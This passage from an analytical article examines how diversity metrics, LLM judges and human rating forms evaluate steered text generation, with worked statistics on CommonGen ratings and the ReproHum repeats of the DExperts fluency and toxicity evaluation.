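When the sentences were nonsense, the mean cosine distance between embeddings rose 57%, from 26.8 to 42.0, while the self-BLEU-based score rose by less than 2%. Sentences such as "The frisbee decided to throw the dog sky-high" do differ from one another, so a higher score is defensible. But a steered system that started writing fluent nonsense would look much more diverse by embeddings and about the same by self-BLEU. Neither measure is informative without a separate check of quality.

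One of the published averages must also be wrong. A Vendi score cannot increase when its order increases, yet the averages for nonsense sets are 2.59 at order 0.5 and 2.63 at order 1. This error makes the Vendi scores for nonsense sets hard to interpret, but it does not affect the cosine or Chamfer results.

### Is GPT-4o's view of diversity the right one?

The accuracy figures depend on GPT-4o judging diversity as people do. To check this, Zhang and colleagues showed five people with linguistic training 70 pairs of sets and asked which set in each pair was more diverse. GPT-4o agreed with them 80.6% of the time on average, with a margin of error of roughly nine points either way because there were only 70 pairs. This was the highest of six results the researchers got by varying GPT-4o's temperature, and the lowest was 77.4%.

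The five people agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa = 0.45). If they chose the first and second sets equally often, two of them would have agreed on about 73% of pairs. People often disagree about diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also found that people agreed less about the diversity-related features of stories, such as genre and tone, than about quality.

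A bigger weakness is that all 70 pairs used to check GPT-4o against people contained good sentences, while self-BLEU's worst results came from bad ones. GPT-4o was told that diverse sentences should enrich the theme without sacrificing realism, so when both sets were bad, it had to decide which kind of damage left more diversity. Self-BLEU rates shuffled words as more diverse than nonsense, and mean cosine distance does the reverse. If GPT-4o also usually chose nonsense, that alone could explain why self-BLEU agreed with it only 27.6% of the time. People might well make the same choice, but the study does not establish that.

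Results on two other datasets are also less one-sided. In ComVE, systems explain why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense. Self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o in 77.3% of pairs, and the embedding-based Vendi score agreed in 77.4%. In DimonGen, systems describe relationships between two concepts. Self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o in 59.7% of pairs there, and the Vendi score in 67.2%. Both tests used sentences from earlier systems that had not been deliberately damaged.

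The researchers then damaged ComVE sentences in the same three ways. Every measure fell below 50%, with self-BLEU-3 at 21.7% and the embedding measures at about 38%. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that embedding measures are reliable whatever the quality of the text. Either the embedding measures or GPT-4o fails on some kinds of bad text.

There is good evidence for preferring embedding-based measures to self-BLEU when sentences make sense, although their advantage is modest. For damaged text, the evidence shows that self-BLEU scores disorder as diversity, but it does not show that any other measure handles such text well.

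### Human evidence on wording and content

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had people create sets of texts with known differences in diversity, so they didn't need software to judge it. They distinguish diversity of form, or how something is expressed, from diversity of content, or what is expressed. For example, "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in content as answers to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", while "Not much" and "Very little, it was uneventful" differ only in form.

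Crowd workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times. A good measure of content diversity should give the original five a higher score than the rephrasings. The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to a comment and completing a three-word prompt. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

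| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| N-gram cosine similarity, reversed | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Sentence embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

These are Spearman correlations with the intended level of diversity. Because that level has only two values, even a perfect measure could reach only about 0.87, and the human ratings for story endings came close to that maximum. Tevet and Berant did not test self-BLEU, but the measure in the second row is closely related, since it also averages n-gram overlap over pairs of outputs. It did no better than distinct-n.

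The ranking reversed when Tevet and Berant varied the temperature of a language model instead. Distinct-n then correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They conclude that temperature mainly changes wording, which n-gram measures detect well. A study that raises the temperature and reports better self-BLEU may therefore have shown only that the phrasing became more varied.

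Human ratings of diversity must be collected carefully. In a pilot study, people gave low diversity ratings to sets of poor sentences even when the sentences differed, so the researchers later had workers rate quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity. Workers also struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of every pair, which cost three times as much and correlated less with temperature (for replies, 0.74 versus 0.81).

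### Detecting finer differences

Newer studies suggest that n-gram measures are best at detecting large differences in diversity. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three kinds of diversity measure on sets of ten creative responses. N-gram measures neared their maximum once an LLM judge's score reached 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising through all five levels. Once a system's outputs share few phrases, self-BLEU can show little further improvement.

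Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found a similar limit in solutions to mathematics problems. They used GPT-5.2, which had matched human labels on 85% of 80 test pairs, to group correct solutions by their underlying approach. They then compared pairs of four-solution sets, where one set used one more approach than the other. Self-BLEU and four other measures did well at telling sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four.

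They trace the problem to two features of the solutions, using word-pair overlap and embedding distance as examples. Correct solutions share a lot of text, such as restated conditions, whatever their approach, and this hides the differences between them. Rewording can also make two versions of one approach look more different than two separate approaches. CommonGen's required words are likely to cause the first problem too, although mathematical solutions are much longer and share more than a few words.

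Lee and colleagues also show that training a model on a score like self-BLEU can fail to preserve the variety of its approaches. One method, DIVER, rewards a model for correct solutions that have low BLEU overlap with its other solutions. In 16 correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, they found an average of 2.30 approaches before training, 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 1.52 with the reward for low overlap. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

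### Choosing an embedding-based measure

Replacing self-BLEU with an embedding-based measure still requires choosing which one to use. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They separately varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, and how different the topics were. No measure responded to only one of the three. Mean cosine distance, the most common choice, was among the weaker measures. Graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, followed by others including Chamfer distance (0.82) and the Vendi score (0.77).

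The ranking may not apply to steered text, because CommonGen studies compare perhaps four sentences about one scene, not thousands about dozens of topics. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, mean cosine distance also came within four points of the embedding-based Vendi score. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five experts compared sets of proposals, and their choices matched the Vendi score in 87% of cases and mean cosine distance in 81%.

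Results also depend on the embedding model. Su and colleagues found that mean cosine distance detected uneven topics poorly with one model and well with another. An embedding model that represents writing style could not detect differences in topic at all. Embeddings may also miss role reversals like the one between outputs A and C, which contain the same words. Anyone planning to use embeddings on CommonGen could check for this first by scoring pairs of sentences with the roles swapped.

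## What are people asked when they rate commonsense and fluency?

Output C, "A ball runs after a dog in the park", reverses the roles of the dog and the ball. Any reader can see this, but coverage cannot detect it and embeddings may miss it. Whether human ratings reflect the fault depends on what raters are asked. Researchers ask, in different combinations, whether a sentence makes sense, is grammatical and uses the required words, and whether the rater likes it. They often publish the answers under similar names.

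### Three rating forms for CommonGen

Zhang and colleagues, who developed GeLaTo, had raters answer four questions with Yes (3 points), Somewhat (2) or No (1). The questions were whether the sentence is well-formed, whether it describes a plausible scenario, whether it includes the concepts meaningfully, and whether, considering those answers, it combines all the concepts into a well-formed and plausible scenario. On the third question, merely listing the words does not earn a Yes, and a sentence that contains every concept but uses only some of them meaningfully gets Somewhat.

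Tian and colleagues tried to separate commonsense from other qualities. Their raters gave a sentence a 4 if they could find nothing wrong with its sense and a 1 if most of it made no sense. Tian and colleagues told raters to ignore minor grammatical mistakes, and their worked examples include a 4 for "Dog palying with frisbee in outdoors park on green grass". Anyone who chose less than 4 also had to mark the word or phrase at fault. Raters then scored how much they liked the sentence, considering anything they wished, including humour, creativity and grammar.

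*IFDID* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a third form of rating to evaluate a way of picking tokens meant to make text more varied without losing the required words. Raters scored fluency, diversity, faithfulness and overall quality from 1 (best) to 3. Faithfulness means including all the concepts meaningfully. Raters were not asked whether the scene was plausible, although the task was CommonGen.

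### What the GeLaTo and BOOST ratings found

Zhang and colleagues compared three systems that had all been fine-tuned on CommonGen:

| System | Concepts | Plausibility | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 2.47 | 2.52 | 2.65 | 2.28 |
| NADO | 2.71 | 2.54 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| GeLaTo | 2.73 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 2.60 |

Each sentence had one rater, and Zhang and colleagues do not state how many sentences were rated. They describe GeLaTo as best on every question, but NADO has slightly higher averages for plausibility and quality. Presumably they counted statistically insignificant differences as ties.

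The plausibility scores barely differ, so steering changed how well the systems used the concepts without making the scenes more sensible on average. However, an average plausibility score of 2.52 could mean that 52% of the sentences were rated plausible and 48% a bit awkward, or that 76% were rated plausible and 24% nonsense. Publishing the share of each answer would show which mix produced the score.

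GeLaTo scores 0.06 higher than NADO on the overall question, even though its scores on the other questions are within 0.03 of NADO's and mostly lower. This can happen if GeLaTo's faults cluster in fewer sentences. Suppose a system writes ten sentences and makes three errors, one in grammar, one in sense and one in using the concepts. If the errors fall in three different sentences, seven sentences are faultless, but if they all fall in the same sentence, nine are. Noise could also explain such a small gap.

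Tian and colleagues' method, BOOST, steers a model towards sentences that an automatic commonsense scorer favours. In one comparison on CommonGen, they included systems built on different models as well as human-written sentences:

| Source | Commonsense (1–4) | Liking (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| A\*esque decoding | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| GeLaTo | 3.15 | 2.78 |
| BOOST with GPT-2 | 3.27 | 2.95 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-003) | 3.33 | 3.19 |
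| BOOST with Alpaca, given examples | 3.44 | 3.28 |
| ChatGPT | 3.46 | 3.09 |
| Human writers | 3.49 | 2.99 |

Raters found the human sentences the most sensible but liked them less than those from GPT-3, ChatGPT or BOOST with Alpaca. Tian and colleagues think this is because the human sentences were short and flat, such as "The car drove through the snow."

The paper does not give the number of sentences behind these averages. Its direct comparison of BOOST and ChatGPT used 100 pairs of outputs from a harder dataset, in which the concepts do not normally go together, such as wearing sunglasses at night. Two people judged each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. The judges found that ChatGPT's sentence made more sense in 53 pairs and BOOST's in 30, with 17 ties. Overall, they preferred BOOST's sentence in 47 pairs and ChatGPT's in 28, with 25 ties. Both leads are larger than chance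 would usually produce, so which system appears better depends on whether a paper reports commonsense or overall preference.

### Marking the part that makes no sense

Agreement between raters rose when Tian and colleagues asked them to pay close attention and mark the nonsensical part of a sentence. The Spearman correlation went from 0.56 to 0.67. Since the published score is the average of three ratings, the gain in its reliability is smaller. If r is the average correlation between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula from educational testing estimates the reliability of an average over k raters:

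reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters, this gives 0.79 without marking and 0.86 with it, so marking would remove about a third of the noise. That gain is useful enough to support adding one extra question to a form.

It is weaker evidence that marking itself made the difference, because the raters were also told to concentrate. Tian and colleagues also do not report how many sentences each correlation is based on. If each came from one pair of raters scoring a separate sample, a gap this large would be statistically significant only with about 250 sentences or more per sample. Raters whose scores correlate may still differ in how strict they are.

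Higher agreement also does not show that the ratings became more accurate. Marking phrases may make raters more likely to notice faults within a phrase, such as "eating a telephone", and less likely to notice scenes whose parts are each reasonable but do not belong together. Raters also had to mark a phrase only if they gave a score below 4, so a worker in a hurry could save effort by giving a 4.

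### Fluency questions that also measure sense

A fluency rating is easiest to interpret if it concerns only the language, but many definitions are broader. Elgaar and Amiri, for example, cap the fluency score at 3 out of 5 if the logic is faulty. Meng and colleagues describe fluency as both semantic and syntactic, but they ask raters only whether the sentence is well-formed.

Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, suspected that errors of meaning had affected the fluency ratings in their test of DataTuner, their system for turning structured data into sentences. Crowd workers scored 150 examples from each of four datasets on a seven-point scale, where high fluency meant "grammatical, natural, and could have been produced by a skilled native speaker". On one dataset DataTuner scored 5.23 and a rival 4.54, a wider gap than they expected from the automatic scores.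 They pointed to outputs such as "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which is grammatical but has a person's name where a number belongs.

Separate ratings of accuracy fit this suspicion. On the two datasets where DataTuner's lead in accuracy was largest, at 19 and 40 percentage points, it led by 0.82 and 0.69 in fluency. On the other two, it led by 5 and 6 points in accuracy and by only about 0.2 in fluency. But a better system may improve both, and Harkous and colleagues note that the rival on the first dataset also left unfilled placeholders in its text. Asking people to rate the fluency of pairs like outputs A and C would be a cleaner test, because the two sentences have the same words and grammar, so any consistent gap would come from their meaning.

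A newer form has the same ambiguity in its labels. Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025), in *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, generated sentences from graphs that encode meaning and had students rate their fluency on four levels. The lowest level, "Nonsense", is defined as not understandable, and the highest, "Flawless", as perfectly formed English. Output C fits the definition of "Flawless" and the everyday meaning of "Nonsense". However, raters judged fluency before they saw the reference sentence, so they could not lower a text's fluency score for leaving something out.

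Raters can also confuse qualities that they are asked to rate separately. Meng and colleagues had people rate 100 CommonGen sentences generated by each of seven methods of picking tokens. The table is sorted by fluency. Lower ratings are better, and a higher distinct-2 means more diversity.

| Method | Fluency | Diversity | Overall | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.36 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 0.38 |
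| Temperature sampling | 1.44 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 0.44 |
| Greedy | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| IFDID | 1.56 | 1.16 | 1.56 | 0.48 |
| Top-k sampling | 1.62 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 0.44 |
| IFDID-SIMI, a variant | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.70 | 0.54 |
| Gamma sampling | 1.71 | 1.10 | 1.71 | 0.53 |

Apart from one tie, the overall scores put the methods in the same order as the fluency scores. For the overall score, raters were asked to consider all their earlier answers, but the only criteria mentioned by name were use of the concepts and varied expression. The two methods with the best diversity ratings still came last overall. Either raters cared most about fluency, or awkward sentences lowered their opinion of everything else. IFDID had the lowest perplexity of the seven methods but came fourth for fluency.

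### Outputs B and C on each form

Applying the instructions to output B ("Dog run ball park.") and output C shows how much the choice of form matters. These are the scores that the wording seems to call for, not ratings that anyone has collected:

| Question | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo: sentence quality (3 is best) | 1 | 3 |
| GeLaTo: plausibility (3 is best) | 1, or 3 if the rater imagines a scene | 1 |
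| GeLaTo: concepts (3 is best) | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| BOOST: commonsense (4 is best) | Unclear | 1 or 2 |
| IFDID: fluency (1 is best) | 3 | 1 |
| IFDID: faithfulness (1 is best) | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| DataTuner: fluency (7 is best) | Low | High for grammar, lower for "natural" |
| Elgaar and Amiri: fluency (5 is best) | Low | At most 3 |

Output C gets top marks for fluency on the IFDID form and loses little or nothing on the other questions, because raters aren't asked about the scene. On the GeLaTo form, its fault shows clearly in the plausibility rating. It would also lose points on the BOOST form, though perhaps not enough to get the lowest score. Tian and colleagues tell raters to give a 2 to a sentence in which a supermarket employee watches a customer prepare food, since employees and customers do belong in supermarkets. By the same reasoning, C would get a 2 because balls and dogs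 belong in parks.

Output B is harder to rate. A commonsense question applies only to text that describes something, and readers of B have to supply the event themselves. One rater might picture a dog running after a ball and find nothing odd, while another might decide that four loose words make no sense. Telling raters to ignore minor grammatical mistakes does not help, because these are not minor. Asking raters first whether the text describes a situation, and having them rate plausibility only if it does, would remove the problem.

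### Scoring sentences alone or side by side

People can score each text by itself, which is absolute rating, or compare texts by choosing between them or scoring them together, which is relative rating. Zhang and colleagues used absolute rating and mixed the systems' sentences so that strict and lenient raters would be spread across all the systems. In a small sample, one system could still get more of the strict raters by chance.

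Tian and colleagues asked raters to score each sentence from 1 to 4, but showed them five sentences on the same topic together and told them to compare the five. Harkous and colleagues also displayed all outputs for one input together, citing earlier evidence that this makes ratings more consistent. A strict rater then lowers every system's score by a similar amount, so the differences between systems remain.

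A system's score may depend on the batch in which it is rated. GeLaTo's average commonsense score was 2.45 when Tian and colleagues compared it only with other GPT-2 systems, but 3.15 in the comparison that included ChatGPT and human writers. A\*esque decoding also rose by 0.70, from 2.37 to 3.07. That increase is nearly a quarter of the range of the 1-to-4 scale, and larger than the gap between any two sources in the second comparison. Stronger competition should have made both systems look worse, so different raters or a different selection of sentences are more likely causes. The liking scores hardly changed, and GeLaTo's commonsense score was 0.08 higher than A\*esque decoding's in both batches. Asking raters to choose between two outputs avoids drifting scores, but a system can then win most of its comparisons even when both outputs are poor.

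### Repetition that raters never see

Side-by-side ratings, like ratings of single sentences, can miss a system that keeps writing the same thing. Each group in Tian and colleagues' study contained five sentences, written by different systems for the same input. If one system began every sentence with "A man is", each group would contain only one of its sentences with that opening.

The diversity question on the IFDID form is about the range of words within one sentence, so it does not measure repetition across outputs. Beam search's outputs were the most repetitive as a set, as measured by distinct-2, but raters placed it third for diversity. The diversity ratings also span only 0.09 points, so with 100 sentences per method, much of their order could be noise.

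A person who rates many sentences may notice a pattern in them. One of Tian and colleagues' raters said they were fed up with unimpressive sentences that supposedly had better commonsense. The 1–4 commonsense question didn't ask how impressive a sentence was, so this complaint could affect only the preference score.

### Do people share one common sense?

Averaging three ratings makes sense if each is a noisy estimate of one right answer, but that assumption is doubtful for common sense. In 2024 Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts published 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most people would. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) later used these ratings to assess AI models in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*.

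People disagreed widely about some statements. Of the 21 who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. More people (89%) agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and everyone who rated that statement expected most others to agree. Nguyen and colleagues also scored each statement by how widely people shared it as common sense. These scores had a reliability of only 0.60, although about 23 people had rated each statement.

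With three raters, contested statements give unstable results even if every rater is careful and would answer the same way again. If a share p of the population agrees, the chance that at least two of three raters agree is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If 89% of people would give the same answer, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will give that answer 97% of the time. If 57% would, the figure is 60%, so two groups of three would often reach opposite verdicts. Adding raters would bring the observed share closer to 57%, but it would not make the majority view correct.

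CommonGen sentences are probably less divisive than these statements, many of which were aphorisms or opinions. Nguyen and colleagues found that people agree more about simple, literal statements. Few readers would think it makes sense for a ball to chase a dog. They are more likely to disagree about sentences like GeLaTo's "A dog is playing a game on a table next to a fireplace", which is odd but possible. Tian and colleagues' instructions allow for such cases. They accept a rating of either 2 or 3 for one strange sentence about a foot sticking to a face, depending on the rater's feelings.

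### Arguments can change plausibility ratings

Part of the disagreement comes from what raters imagine. A dropped glass usually breaks, but it might bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether pointing out such circumstances sways people. They took 100 questions from two commonsense tests, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, each with the official answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against the plausibility of every answer. People then gave 3,000 ratings from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one argument or both. The table gives the change in the average rating compared with no argument:

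| Answer | Argument shown | Social IQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | For | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| Official | Against | −1.39 | −1.08 |
| Official | Both | −0.75 | −0.65 |
| Wrong | For | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Wrong | Against | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | Both | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Across both kinds of answer, an argument against an answer lowered its ratings by 0.94 on Social IQA and 0.76 on CommonsenseQA. The arguments raised possibilities that a rater might have overlooked, but contained no new facts about the situation.

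Oddly, arguments in favour lowered the ratings of official answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious as merely "plausible" makes people doubt it. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the new raters may simply have avoided the ends of the scale. That would lower the ratings of good answers and raise those of bad ones, which is what happened when the argument was favourable. Comparing arguments for and against avoids this problem, since both sets of ratings were new. The difference was 1.05 points on Social IQA and 0.77 on CommonsenseQA. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

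Raters of steered text do not normally read arguments, but they can think of their own. Someone who imagines the park on a slope, with a ball rolling down behind a running dog, might give output C a 3 for commonsense where others give it a 1. A form could reduce this variation by asking how likely the scene is in ordinary circumstances instead of whether it is possible. Asking raters to mark the nonsensical part may also affect their ratings, because it prompts them to look for arguments against the sentence. If their own arguments work like those from GPT-4o, marking would lower scores as well as increase agreement. Tian and colleagues report only the change in agreement.

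## Would other raters give the same answer?

In Tian and colleagues' study, GeLaTo's average commonsense score was 0.70 higher in one batch of ratings than in another, so published ratings may depend a good deal on who gave them. The direct way to test this is to show new people the same texts and ask them the same question. Researchers seldom do this, but in 2024 two laboratories independently repeated the human evaluation of one steering method.

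### The DExperts evaluation and its two repeats

Alisa Liu and colleagues published the method, DExperts, in 2021. It steers a model away from toxic language by adjusting token probabilities according to two other models, an "expert" trained on the desired kind of text and an "anti-expert" trained on the undesired kind. Liu and colleagues took 120 non-toxic openings and compared DExperts' continuations with those of four baselines: GPT-2, DAPT (a model with extra training on suitable text), and PPLM and GeDi, which also steer a model while it writes. They used two pairs of continuations for each opening and baseline, or 960 pairs in total. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair, choosing the less toxic, more fluent and more topical continuation. They could also answer that the two were equal.

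Both repeats were part of ReproHum, a project in which more than 20 laboratories repeat published human evaluations under a common protocol. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, recruited 96 raters for the Heriot-Watt University repeat, and González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-3*, recruited 90 for the University of Santiago de Compostela repeat. Three raters again judged each pair. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, compared the fluency results. Each cell below gives the percentages of judgements that favoured DExperts, called the texts equal and favoured the baseline, in that order.

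| Baseline | Original | Heriot-Watt | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 39 / 23 / 38 | 35 / 32 / 33 |
| DAPT | 26 / 39 / 35 | 42 / 19 / 40 | 30 / 29 / 41 |
| PPLM | 37 / 33 / 31 | 47 / 19 / 33 | 39 / 28 / 33 |
| GeDi | 36 / 35 / 28 | 45 / 20 / 35 | 36 / 29 / 35 |

The new raters answered "equal" less often in every comparison. On average, the share of "equal" answers fell from 37% to 20% at Heriot-Watt and to 30% at Santiago. This drop alone can raise the share of answers that favour DExperts. In the comparison with GPT-2, for example, that share rose from 30% to 39% at Heriot-Watt, but the share favouring GPT-2 rose almost as much, from 30% to 38%.

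Dinkar and colleagues wrote that they could not reproduce the original results, while González-Corbelle and colleagues considered the evaluation reproducible. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same result. Belz and Thomson treated the most common answer in each comparison as the finding. By that rule, each repeat confirmed two of the four original findings, that DExperts beat PPLM and that it beat GeDi, and the original finding for DAPT was "equal". If the finding is instead which system won more often, Santiago also confirmed DAPT's advantage over DExperts.

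Correlations are no more decisive. Dinkar and colleagues compared the four shares favouring DExperts with the original four and got a rank correlation of 0.8, which they treated as a failure because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). But with only four values, even a perfect rank correlation has an exact two-sided p-value of 0.083, so no result could have been significant. Belz and Thomson correlated all twelve percentages in each column, including the "equal" answers, and got −0.18 for the same pair of studies.

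It is unclear why the new raters chose "equal" less often. Liu and colleagues had chosen Mechanical Turk workers whom their group already considered reliable, and these workers could rate as many or as few pairs as they liked. Both laboratories had to recruit through Prolific, another crowdsourcing site, and give each person a fixed batch of 30 or 32 pairs. Heriot-Watt had the fewest "equal" answers and was the only one of the three to ask about fluency alone. Its raters may have used that question to express any preference because they had no other question to answer, though nobody has tested this.

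Only Santiago repeated the toxicity question, which matters more for a method designed to reduce toxicity. In the original study, raters chose DExperts' text as less toxic more often than each baseline's. In the repeat, this held against GPT-2 and PPLM, but DExperts and GeDi tied at 20% each. Raters chose DAPT over DExperts in the repeat, by 25% of judgements to 17%, whereas in the original they had favoured DExperts by 18% to 15%.

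### How precise is a preference share?

Some differences between groups of raters are bound to occur by chance. If a share p of n independent judgements favours a system, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Each DExperts comparison had 240 pairs and 720 judgements, so the margin for a share of 26% is 3.2 percentage points. But three judgements of one pair are not fully independent, because all three raters see the same texts. If k raters judge each pair and r is the average correlation between them, the effective number of judgements is:

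n = (pairs × k) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Dinkar and colleagues measured an average agreement of 0.13 (Krippendorff's alpha), which can stand in for r. The 720 judgements are then worth about 571 independent ones. The same assumption gives these margins for a system that wins 40% of judgements:

| Pairs | Raters per pair | Judgements | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 120 | ±9.8 |
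| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.6 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±6.2 |
| 240 | 3 | 720 | ±4.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±4.0 |
| 720 | 1 | 720 | ±3.6 |

A study with 100 pairs and 20 raters per pair is no more precise than one with 240 pairs and three raters per pair, though it needs almost three times as many judgements. When comparing two systems, it is usually better to pay for more texts than for more raters per text.

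Readers mostly want to know which system is ahead, and a lead is less certain than a share. If a and b are the shares favouring each system:

margin of the lead = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

For the DExperts comparisons this comes to about 7 points. The true margins are somewhat wider, because the calculation treats one rater's answers to different pairs as independent. The leads, in percentage points, were as follows, with a minus sign where the baseline was ahead:

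| Baseline | Original | Heriot-Watt | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| DAPT | −9 | +2 | −11 |
| PPLM | +6 | +14 | +6 |
| GeDi | +8 | +10 | +1 |

Only five of the twelve leads are larger than their margin. The combined margin for comparing two studies is about 10 points, and the only larger changes involve DAPT at Heriot-Watt. The results for GPT-2, PPLM and GeDi are consistent with the three groups of raters having the same underlying preferences but differing in how readily they answered "equal". The share favouring DExperts over DAPT rose from 26% to 42%. That rise is far too large to be sampling noise, but much of it comes from the drop in "equal" answers.

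### Twenty raters, a second attempt and a new definition

Dinkar and colleagues divided the 960 pairs into 32 batches of 30, each with its own three raters. Alpha averaged 0.13 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.35. Given how often these raters used each of the three answers, two of them would agree on roughly 36% of pairs by chance. An alpha of 0.13 means they agreed on about 44%. Raters took 12.5 minutes per batch on average, or 25 seconds per pair to read an opening and two continuations and choose between them.

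The researchers then took the two batches with the lowest agreement and the two with the highest, and ran three further tests. In one, they added 17 raters to each batch to make 20. In another, they replaced the definition of fluency. These are the alphas:

| Batch | Three raters | Twenty raters | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −0.077 | 0.165 | 0.200 |
| 3 | −0.070 | 0.115 | −0.028 |
| 20 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.177 |
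| 21 | 0.349 | 0.128 | 0.281 |

With three raters per batch, batch 21 had the highest agreement and batch 13 the lowest. With 20 raters, batch 21 had lower agreement than batch 13. Most of the original spread between batches was therefore noise from having so few raters. Adding raters makes the estimate of alpha more accurate, but it doesn't make people agree more, so there is no reason to expect alpha to rise overall.

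The larger group also changed the results of every comparison, and DAPT went from less fluent than DExperts to more fluent. Dinkar and colleagues take this as evidence that three ratings per pair are too few. The new result has the same direction as the original and Santiago, which supports their conclusion. But the four batches contain only about 30 pairs per baseline, chosen for their extreme agreement rather than at random. Even with 20 raters per pair, a lead measured on 30 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 points when generalised to other texts. The reversal could have come from the choice of pairs as easily as from the extra raters.

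For the third test, the researchers invited the 12 original raters of these batches to repeat the task about a month later, and seven did. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.46, meaning they gave the same answer about 65% of the time. Seven people are a small sample, but the result helps in interpreting the 0.13 agreement between raters, because people who often change their own answers can't be expected to agree closely with one another. Comparing the two figures suggests, very roughly, that about an eighth of the variation in answers reflects a preference that raters share, a third reflects stable personal taste, and the remaining half changes from one occasion to the next.

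One possible reason is that the question was unclear. The original instructions defined a fluent sentence as "grammatically correct and coherent" but didn't explain coherence. One worked example began with a man called Miller being stopped for speeding. In the continuation marked as better, he tells officers that he is a Star Wars fan. In the other, he threatens a motorist over a red light. Dinkar and colleagues point out that the red-light continuation has more to do with the opening, and that neither is entirely coherent.

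Under their new definition, raters had to judge whether the text was grammatical or gibberish, and mark down repetition and "word salad". Agreement rose in two batches where it had been low and fell in the other two, much as it had when they added raters. The average across the four batches was 0.16 in both cases, so the new wording had no clear effect on agreement. Dinkar and colleagues suspect the definition was out of date, since it came from a 2013 study of systems that made many more grammatical errors than GPT-2 does.

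### What low agreement implies

Low agreement does not prove that an evaluation is worthless, because raters also disagree when there is little to choose between the texts. Suppose that raters must pick one of two texts, with no "equal" option. In 15% of pairs, system X's text is clearly better and everyone picks it. In 5%, system Y's is clearly better and everyone picks that. In the other 80%, the texts are equally good and each rater picks at random. Two raters will agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, or 60% in total, which gives an agreement coefficient of only about 0.2 even though neither rater has made a mistake. X still wins 55% of the judgements, and 240 pairs with three raters each would usually be enough to detect its 10-point lead.

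Raters therefore agree less when the systems are similar in quality, and adding one very bad system raises agreement even if the raters are no better. Belz and Thomson question whether agreement is the right indicator of an evaluation's quality, and suggest that repeating the evaluation may be a better test.

Average ratings can be very stable even when individuals differ. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people re-rated 30 items, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. With another 30 people and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. These people rated how likely a conclusion was, not the quality of a text, and few studies of steered text have the budget for 30 raters per item. A correlation this high also requires items that differ clearly from one another.

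Low agreement limits what the ratings can show about a single text. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.13, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.31, and it takes 27 raters to reach 0.8. Even a perfect automatic measure would then be expected to correlate with three-rater averages at no more than √0.31 = 0.56. Tian and colleagues' commonsense ratings are better suited to testing an automatic measure because their raters were much more consistent.

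A low coefficient also doesn't show why raters disagreed. Systems of similar quality, an ambiguous question, hurried raters and real differences of taste can all produce an alpha of 0.13. Telling these causes apart takes further tests, such as asking the same people twice or including some pairs in which one text is obviously worse.

### Same order, lower scores

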